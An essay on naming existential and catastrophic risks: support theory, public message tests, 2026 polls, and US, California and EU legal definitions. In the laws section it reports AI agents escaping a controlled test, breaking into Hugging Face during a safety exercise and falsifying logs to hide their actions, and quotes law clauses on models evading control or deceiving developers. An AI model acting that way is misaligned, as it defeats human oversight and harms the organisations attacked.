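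Dividing a risk by cause can also change how likely people think it is. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people give an event a higher probability when its description spells out, or "unpacks", its components. When people judge several components separately, their answers typically add up to more than the probability they give the whole event.

In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average they gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%. Participants who estimated the chance of death from any natural cause gave only 58%. The two figures should have been the same, because the three smaller categories cover every natural cause. People probably don't think of all the specific causes when they are given only a general phrase.

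The theory describes this using support, the strength of the evidence a person can think of for a hypothesis. The judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. Suppose "an existential catastrophe this century" has a support of 2 for some listener and "no existential catastrophe" has a support of 98. The listener will judge the probability of a catastrophe to be 2%. If a speaker instead lists AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other causes, the listener may think of more evidence, and support for a catastrophe might rise to 4. The judged probability would then be 4 out of 102, or about 3.9%.

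Unpacking can also lower an estimate. A sceptic who listed the many ways humanity could avoid disaster would increase the support for the alternative, making catastrophe seem less likely. The theory predicts that "existential risk" will sound less likely than a list of its causes, but not which estimate is more accurate. In the experiment on deaths, the list happened to give the more accurate answer, since more than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes. There are no comparable records for existential catastrophes. *Support Theory* reports that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so a speaker who wanted to reduce it could ask how many of a thousand worlds like ours would suffer such a catastrophe.

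A test of this prediction would need at least two groups, one estimating the total existential risk and the other estimating the risk from each cause, including a category for everything else. The 2022 forecasting tournament was not such a test, because participants forecast both the total and the main causes and could compare their answers. The superforecasters' medians don't show the predicted pattern. Their median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.5%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the list leaves out some causes and medians don't have to add up.

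The researchers would also have to deal with Harth's problem. Official statistics assign almost every death one underlying cause, so estimates for separate causes should add up to the total. But an existential catastrophe can have joint causes. In the example of the war and the virus, a consistent person could give 3% for catastrophes involving nuclear war, 3% for those involving an engineered virus and 4% for the total. Researchers might mistake this discrepancy for a psychological bias unless they asked about the joint scenario separately or told participants which cause to count it under.

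## How people respond to the different names

For years, people in effective altruism argued about names without asking the public. In *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities complained that the debate had gone on "almost entirely in the absence of empirical data", and reported three pilot studies. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* describes a grant of $88,240 for experiments of this kind. The results came out in November 2024, over a year after Open Philanthropy named its own team "Global Catastrophic Risks", so they can't have prompted that choice.

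### Names with and without explanations

In the study that came closest to testing the names themselves, researchers randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to three groups: 690 saw only names, such as "longtermism", 696 saw only descriptions, and 710 saw both. Participants rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". The researchers told the names-only group to judge by the name, whether or not they had heard it before.

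Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably because they couldn't tell what the names meant. The exceptions were "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", a vaguely pleasant phrase included for comparison. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind the two giving labels. "Existential security" did rather badly and "longtermism" very badly. Longtermism also did badly when participants saw its description, with or without the name, and they picked it as their least favourite more often than any other item.

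The description of longtermism may have put people off as much as the name did. It referred to influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and mentioned no particular danger. The risk labels came with lists of familiar threats, which, according to support theory, should also have made the danger seem more likely. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that people may dislike an "-ism", find the name unclear or prefer something concrete. The study can't separate these explanations.

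"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" allow a cleaner comparison because both had the same description, a field that seeks to reduce risks from threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technology. People who saw names with descriptions were randomly shown one of the two names with this description, which isolates the effect of the name. The researchers list the good performance of "global catastrophic risk reduction" among their main findings, but don't say there how it compared with "existential risk reduction". They also found that people were more positive about nearly every item except longtermism when it had a description. The choice between the two names may therefore not matter much when a speaker has time to explain the work.

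However, the shared description mentions threats to civilisation without saying whether the damage would be permanent, so it fits "global catastrophic risk" better than Ord's concept. Participants who liked "existential risk reduction" were approving of work against pandemics and wars, so their answers don't show whether the public would also support efforts to prevent a comfortable dystopia.

### What MacAskill reported in 2022

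Rethink Priorities also ran the message tests that MacAskill cited in his reply to Alexander. He said that educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. As terms for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, and "existential risk" did a fair amount worse. The tests included no message about AI risk. When the researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this showed very much.

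This evidence is second-hand. A commenter couldn't find the results on Rethink Priorities' website. MacAskill had quoted the three most successful messages, and the same commenter thought two of them were much more about risk than about longtermism.

In the 2024 study, Americans preferred "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism" as a name. Both this finding and MacAskill's account of longtermism could be right, though they seem hard to reconcile. Rethink Priorities warns that its results don't show that longtermist messages fail, because its earlier tests found that some worked much better than others. A well-written appeal on behalf of future generations might succeed even if the word "longtermism" puts people off. People liked "global catastrophic risk" in both rounds of testing, and no other label has such consistent support, although the two rounds are not fully independent because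 the same organisation ran them.

### Broad names against separate causes

In the study most relevant to the dispute between Zabel and her critic, about 1,200 British adults rated several broad ideas and several causes, each with a name and a description, on a seven-point scale. The table gives the averages that one of the researchers reported in the comments. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person would rate AI safety above the item, so 50% would mean no overall preference.

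| Item | Average rating out of 7 | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction scored almost the same, and pandemic preparedness did about as well. Effective altruism and climate change action scored about the same as effective giving. Longtermism scored far lower, but its average was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so British respondents were more lukewarm than hostile towards it.

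These results give little support to either side. One of the researchers corrected an automated summary under the post, which had claimed that people generally preferred specific causes to broad concepts. A broad label for catastrophic risks did as well as two of the causes it covers, and better than the familiar cause of climate change. Some of its appeal may have come from those causes, since its description mentioned pandemics and dangerous technology. Apart from climate change action, items naming a danger did better than those naming a moral outlook or a way of giving. That supports Zabel's wish to talk less about effective altruism and longtermism, but not her choice of "existential risk" as the replacement, because the British study didn't include that term.

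The researchers also asked which topic people most wanted to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness did fairly poorly, even though people liked it. The researchers suspect that people felt they knew enough about pandemics after COVID-19. If so, "pandemic preparedness" might be a good name to use in a budget but a poor one for drawing people to a public lecture.

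### Mentioning extinction

In a further study, about 1,400 American adults said how much they liked movements that direct resources to eight causes. They saw descriptions without names. Each cause had a moderate description and one that the researchers expected to be more controversial, and about 700 people saw each. The moderate description of AI work was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the other was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction.

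People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, by a large margin for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. They liked both versions equally for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities doesn't put AI in either group.

The pandemic result is the most useful one here. The moderate message was about strengthening health systems, while the other warned that future pandemics, including man-made ones, could threaten "the destruction of humanity". The warning had no detectable negative effect. The researchers think COVID-19 may have made such statements sound less alarmist. If that is right, the same words could work less well for a danger that people have never experienced. The two messages in each pair also differ in several ways, so even a large gap between them couldn't be attributed to the mention of extinction alone.

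### From liking to acting

Rethink Priorities told readers not to change their minds too much on the basis of these pilots. Each participant rated several items, which makes a small sample more informative but also encourages comparison. AI safety may look better next to longtermism than it would on its own. Someone who passes a poster sees only one name, so a test of that situation would have to show each participant only one. A commenter proposed adding an item everyone would consider mediocre, such as "Effective Lawnmowing", to help readers judge how bad the low scores were.

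The larger problem is that people can like a name without being willing to support the cause. The original proposal, Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, described plans to compare how popular, persuasive and interesting the names were. The pilots measured only popularity and, in Britain, interest. The researchers hoped to show people realistic adverts later and ask whether they would join a mailing list.

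Such a test would need many more participants than the American study of names, which had about 700 in each group. Suppose that 10% of people would sign up after seeing one name and 12% after seeing another. A recruiter would value that difference, because it means a fifth more sign-ups. But researchers would need roughly 3,800 people for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard.

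Intuition about how people will respond to a name isn't a good substitute for testing. The researchers opened six betting markets on Manifold, a forecasting site, to see whether people could guess six of the statistically significant results. Bettors favoured the right answer on two, expecting Americans to prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security" and to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". All four mistakes concerned the British study. In three of them, bettors expected effective giving or effective altruism to beat a label for a danger.

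The markets' favourites had probabilities of only 62% to 72%, which together implied about four right answers out of six. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated markets would still get two or fewer right about a tenth of the time. So the markets may have been unlucky, but they did no better than you would expect from tossing a coin.

### Which AI messages people choose

Campaigners who want people to sign petitions or contact their representatives have run a different kind of test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk has failed to mobilise the public against the dangers of AI. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation and say they want to build public demand for regulation. They list human extinction among the possible results of AI, but disagree with other campaigners about how to talk to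 the public.

A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored high if participants often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

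Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Existential risk came last overall and was among the bottom two themes for most groups. The abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is an overstatement, because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice like this ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 30 in 100 readers to sign a petition, one about children 28, and one about extinction 25. People who saw all three side by side might choose extinction last nearly every time, even though it was almost as effective. Surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite suggest this could be happening. About 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing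 control of AI, and in the foundation's own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People seem to worry about all of these to a similar degree when they don't have to choose.

Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme, so different messages about existential risk might have done better or worse. One mental health message, about someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

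The test measured which danger from AI people found most compelling, and no participant was given the same danger under two labels. It therefore can't show whether "extinction risk" works better than "existential risk", or whether either works for pandemics. The results are still evidence against starting with extinction if an audience will hear several appeals about AI and remember only one. Even then, the most popular theme may not be the best one for a campaign. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

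Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result by arguing that people dismiss reminders of death to defend themselves, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. The first reason doesn't fit the result for pandemics well, since Americans liked the description that mentioned the destruction of humanity as much as the one that didn't. Experience may matter more than fear of death, since most adults remember a pandemic but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

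### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the existential label worry that it draws so much attention to extinction that people may neglect harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, though one included 1,500 British participants.

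Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the journalists' writing wouldn't affect the comparison. In the first experiment, people then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third, they answered all three questions.

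Headlines warning of existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. These increases are small, but they are evidence against the idea that most people dismiss such warnings.

The evidence of distraction was weak. In the experiment that included British participants, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, they found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines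 had no effect.

In every group of the largest experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This fits the low ranking of existential risk among the Seismic Foundation's messages. People can find extinction less pressing than unemployment and still take it more seriously after reading about it than they did before.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from this research that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments support a narrower conclusion. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. She and Gilardi measured what individuals thought shortly after reading a few headlines. Critics also worry about legislators' limited time and funders' limited budgets,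 and a grant for work on extinction may well leave less money for other work. But a charity that uses "existential" in its publicity has little reason to fear that its readers will stop caring about biased algorithms.

### Changing the words or changing the message

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, who varied the subject of the headlines, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the subject the same and varied the wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave American participants seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some people read versions that described the systems in human terms, for example by saying nobody understands "how they think". For others, the researchers replaced such phrases with neutral ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic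 dangers from AI. The researchers collected responses between January and May 2026 and had 815 after removing people who failed a reading test.

The human terms made almost no difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including views on whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it would replace workers. The evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe led readers to see AI's effect on society as less positive and to have less confidence in safety tests. The data fitted a change better than no change, by a factor of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety tests. The answers about losing control were inconclusive, which is surprising given what these people had just read.

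Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible and fits Schubert's finding that a few sentences about the long-term future changed how people judged extinction. But Hou and colleagues' comparison is somewhat uneven, because a whole packet about catastrophe is a much bigger change than a few dozen altered phrases. They also allow that the effects of wording could build up with repeated exposure, and people see a movement's name repeatedly.

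The best-studied case of one problem with two names is climate change. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, asked 2,267 American adults whether they thought it was happening. Among Republicans, 44% said yes when the question used "global warming" and 60% when it used "climate change". Among Democrats, the figures were about 87% and 86%. The description in the question changed along with the name. In the "global warming" version, the world's temperature "may have been going up", and in the "climate change" version, it "may have been changing". A Republican who believed that temperatures change but don't rise could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

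Other studies found smaller effects when they measured how serious people thought the problem was or how willing they were to act. Villar and Krosnick (2011), in *Global warming vs. climate change, taxes vs. prices*, asked Americans how serious the problem was. The choice of name made no difference in the sample as a whole, because Republicans thought "climate change" sounded more serious and Democrats thought "global warming" did. Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024), tested ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global boiling", on about 6,000 people in 63 countries. None made people noticeably more willing to act.

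If names for existential risk work like names for climate change, choosing between them will do little to get people to act. But they may work differently, because almost everyone had an opinion about the climate before the studies, whereas many people who hear "longtermism" have only the word to go on. A name could therefore matter more when people first hear of an idea than it does later. The climate studies also show that the same name can attract one political group and repel another, which an average over the whole public would hide. In Rethink Priorities' study of descriptions, Democrats were the most favourable to every cause and Republicans the least, with the widest gap on climate change. A campaign that needs support from both parties should therefore look at its results for each party separately.

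### Polls and experiments of 2026

The public has heard much more about AI wiping out humanity since Rethink Priorities ran its pilots. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Several polls followed within weeks.

Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", but that is roughly the total for all three answers. Among supporters of the two main parties, the same total was 61% on the right and 72% on the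 left, a much smaller gap than Americans show on many political questions.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to do harm than about this threat. "AI risk" covers both dangers, but listeners may think first of criminals using chatbots.

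These figures weaken the claim that the public finds extinction too strange to think about. They don't contradict the Seismic Foundation's ranking, because someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may still be more moved by a message about jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were worried about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

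It is also unclear how much the incidents changed people's minds. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question first appeared in March. If the August sample was about as large, chance could produce a three-point rise. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so some people may have been responding to those calls more than to the incidents.

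In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) also surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March, before and after they heard the argument for extinction risk. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk, and Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation he led. They asked people for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. This wording is close to the technical meaning of existential risk, though the question didn't use the term.

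Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest kept them the same. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them.

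Kestin and Soares show that a blunt message about death doesn't make every audience defensive. Trippenbach and colleagues had used the title of Soares's book as their example of a message that people would probably dismiss. But the people Kestin and Soares surveyed had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% of them already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The talk also lasted about an hour with questions, so the audience was responding to an argument as well as a name.

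Kestin and Soares held their event, and Hou and colleagues finished collecting responses, before the summer's incidents. The September polls came afterwards, but their questions were about AI itself and did not compare names for the danger. Rethink Priorities' shared description would be a good starting point for a new comparison. Researchers could give each person either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" and count how many sign up to hear more for each name.

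## How laws and governments name the risks

Naming a risk is harder for legislators than for a charity, which can choose whichever name brings in the most sign-ups. A label in a law can require someone to spend money or expose them to a fine, so legislators have to decide how bad an outcome must be before the label applies, who must then act, and how to tell whether they have.

### What Congress defined in 2022

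In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence law. The Act added definitions of the field's two main terms to Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale.

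The first definition is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. Congress adopted the everyday meaning of "existential", which Swoboda and colleagues later recommended for the debate about AI. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential risk in American law, though it could be a global catastrophic one if it set civilisation back. The second definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a cost, so officials could disagree about whether COVID-19, which did great harm around the world, harmed or set back civilisation.

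A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", is looser still. The bill that U.S. senators introduced covered only threats that could significantly harm civilisation, destroy it or lead to human extinction. The final text also covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". American law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so a cyberattack that could shut down the American power grid for months might count as a global catastrophic and existential threat even if it affected no other country.

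Congress also gave examples: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and drastic climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The list does not name AI, but *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, a report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022), gives it as an example of an emerging risk.

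These definitions can be vague because so little depends on them. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment, with help from officials at agencies ranging from the Treasury to NASA. But the U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. The bill that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved would have gone further, creating an apparently permanent committee of senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, and requiring a report on whether the government could keep functioning through each catastrophe. Neither provision is in the final law. Even that bill placed no obligations on companies or local governments, which made a broad term easier to agree on, and the senators approved it by voice vote.

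### The assessment

Congress required the assessment to include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and, "where reasonably feasible and credible", separate estimates for the most worrying threats. The law has no rule for scenarios with joint causes, such as a nuclear war followed by an engineered virus, so the assessors have to choose one or risk counting the same catastrophe twice.

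Congress also asked for a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones. This means someone has to look for dangers that have no dedicated department, which separate laws on pandemics and nuclear weapons would not ensure.

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) appeared at the end of October, about ten months after the legal deadline. A summary by New Space Economy, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, lists the six dangers RAND covers as AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. These match the examples in the law, except that AI replaces "emerging technologies". An early chapter of RAND's report explains the two risk terms and includes a section on different interpretations of human extinction, so even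 the narrower of Congress's definitions needed some explanation.

It is not entirely clear whose assessment this is. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described it as a Department of Homeland Security publication, but RAND warns that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. Readers could easily take the estimates for the government's own view.

The law requires a new report only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. One drawback of putting every danger under one legal heading is that they all share this schedule, which is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, whose danger hardly changes in a decade, but much too slow for AI. RAND finished its report before most of the AI systems that people now worry about existed. Congress did ask for proposals on how to assess the risks continuously, so officials need not wait until 2033.

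### California's threshold of 50 people

California took the opposite approach in September 2025, when it enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law about a single technology. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

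- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Bostrom and Cirkovic's marker of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's threshold, and their marker of 10 trillion dollars in damage is 10,000 times California's. Even an earthquake that killed 10,000 people, which they considered too small to count, would cause 200 times as many deaths as California's threshold.

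The threshold of 50 people has no scientific basis. An earlier California Assembly analysis put it at more than 100, and the Assembly's later analysis, *SB 53*, put it at 50. A low threshold still makes sense for this law, because a model that could help someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people might also help them release a more contagious one that kills millions. The developer would have to assess such a model even if it had not worked out how far the disease would spread. But "catastrophic" then covers everything from a bad terrorist attack to the end of civilisation, so someone who reads that a company has assessed its "catastrophic risk" cannot tell which it meant.

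The law's exclusions matter as much as the number. Information doesn't count if much the same information is publicly available without an AI model. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage. Lawful activity by the federal government is exempt, however many people it harms. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law does not cover the gradual accumulation of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes. A law has to settle such cases, which a writer on existential risk could leave open, because lawyers would otherwise argue over them in court.

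### How California checks compliance

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties under SB 53. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a report, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. All frontier developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

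The Attorney General only has to show that a large company failed to publish its plan, broke it, or missed a report, not that a model nearly killed 50 people. This makes the law fairly easy to enforce. But each company sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous, so a company with an undemanding plan could comply without being very safe.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, though it sounds like the kind of event the law is about. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody has reported that the attack did.

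Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception must be aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the falsified logs were part of OpenAI's monitoring, and whether a test of one ability was "designed" to bring out another. The scholars' definition is easier to apply, since the attack was obviously not a global catastrophe, but an official couldn't use it to determine whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

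From 2027, California's Department of Technology must annually review the law's definition of "frontier model" and its two definitions of a developer. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the legislature would have to act on its own initiative to change the figure of 50.

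### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a third term, "systemic risk", for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread widely. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants might therefore pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk under California law, or a global catastrophic risk under any definition based on deaths.

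The EU makes this vague definition workable by setting a threshold for the computing used to train a model. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can count operations, which makes this threshold easier to apply than one based on how many deaths a model might cause. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

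A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the term more specific by singling out four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three of these closely resemble risks on California's list. A company that wants to comply with both laws will therefore spend much of its time on the same few dangers, even though the laws label them differently.

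"Systemic risk" is also easy to misread. Bankers use it for the danger that one failure will bring down a whole financial system. One overview in Chin's survey treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate from systemic risks, while the EU term includes them.

| Source | Term | Threshold | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilisation worldwide; no figure | Homeland Security and FEMA |
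| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Developers of frontier models |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market; capabilities presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Global catastrophic risk | No exact line; 10 million deaths is enough, 10,000 is not | Nobody |

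The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Companies therefore have far more reason to dispute the meaning of "systemic risk" than anyone has to dispute the American definitions of 2022.

### Preparing for any disaster or for one

The dispute over broad and specific labels resembles one among emergency planners. In all-hazards planning, a government prepares what almost any disaster would require, such as stores of food, emergency communications and a clear chain of command. In hazard-specific planning, it prepares for each danger separately, with different experts and equipment for each.

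Shared capacities are cheaper because the same generator can keep a hospital running after a hurricane or a cyberattack. They also help in disasters that nobody expected, as does the work on social vulnerability that Liu and colleagues recommend. The case for separate plans is that shared capacities mostly help after a disaster has begun. A food reserve can't stop a virus from escaping from a laboratory, and engineers can deflect an asteroid only if astronomers have found it in time.

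The 2022 Act uses both approaches. The assessment treats threats one by one, but the planning that follows is all-hazards in substance. Under the U.S. Code, officials must supplement existing federal plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident of any kind. They must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces can give little help because they are fighting or otherwise unavailable. They must also encourage people to prepare so that they don't depend on government relief. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise.

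Such a strategy could be very useful after a nuclear attack or a long blackout. It would not help after an existential catastrophe as the law defines it, because there would be no survivors. It helps prevent extinction mainly by keeping a smaller catastrophe from getting worse.

Shared capacity is not enough in a pandemic. COVID-19 left power stations and water pipes intact, but tests, protective equipment and healthy staff were in short supply, and at first there was no vaccine. Some ordinary disaster measures could make a pandemic worse, because moving thousands of people into a sports hall protects them from a flood but can spread a virus. American disaster relief also relies on states helping one another, which is difficult when all of them need help. In April 2020, all fifty states were under a major disaster declaration at once for the first time.

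The United States adopted a hazard-specific plan, the National Biodefense Strategy, in 2018. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the strategy was meant to help the country prepare for incidents such as COVID-19 and for worse ones. The auditors used their own label, "nationally significant biological incident", to distinguish these events from more routine ones. The country still suffered enormous losses when the pandemic came two years after the strategy, so giving a danger its own strategy does not guarantee that vaccines and equipment will be available.

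An AI system that evades human control would be another poor fit for all-hazards planning. Food and generators might help people cope with the damage, but they wouldn't help anyone find the system or shut it down.

### A sentence that rivals could sign

Statements that create no legal duties can be less specific than laws. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies competing to build the technology.

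The sentence combines a cause-specific label with a broad one. It names AI as the cause and extinction as a possible result, and places this unfamiliar danger beside two that governments already spend money on. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, so someone who thinks a nuclear war would leave many survivors could sign without changing their mind. "Societal-scale" was useful here because it has no threshold, but the lack of one would make it useless in SB 53.

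The statement also gives no probability, date or remedy, so one signatory could want to ban larger models while another wanted to build them first and more carefully. This probably helped attract so many prominent people, but it also meant nobody could later accuse a signatory of breaking a promise. The statement is good evidence that these people took extinction from AI seriously, or were willing to be seen doing so, but not that they agreed about what to do.

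### Two names for one dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI but gave them different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

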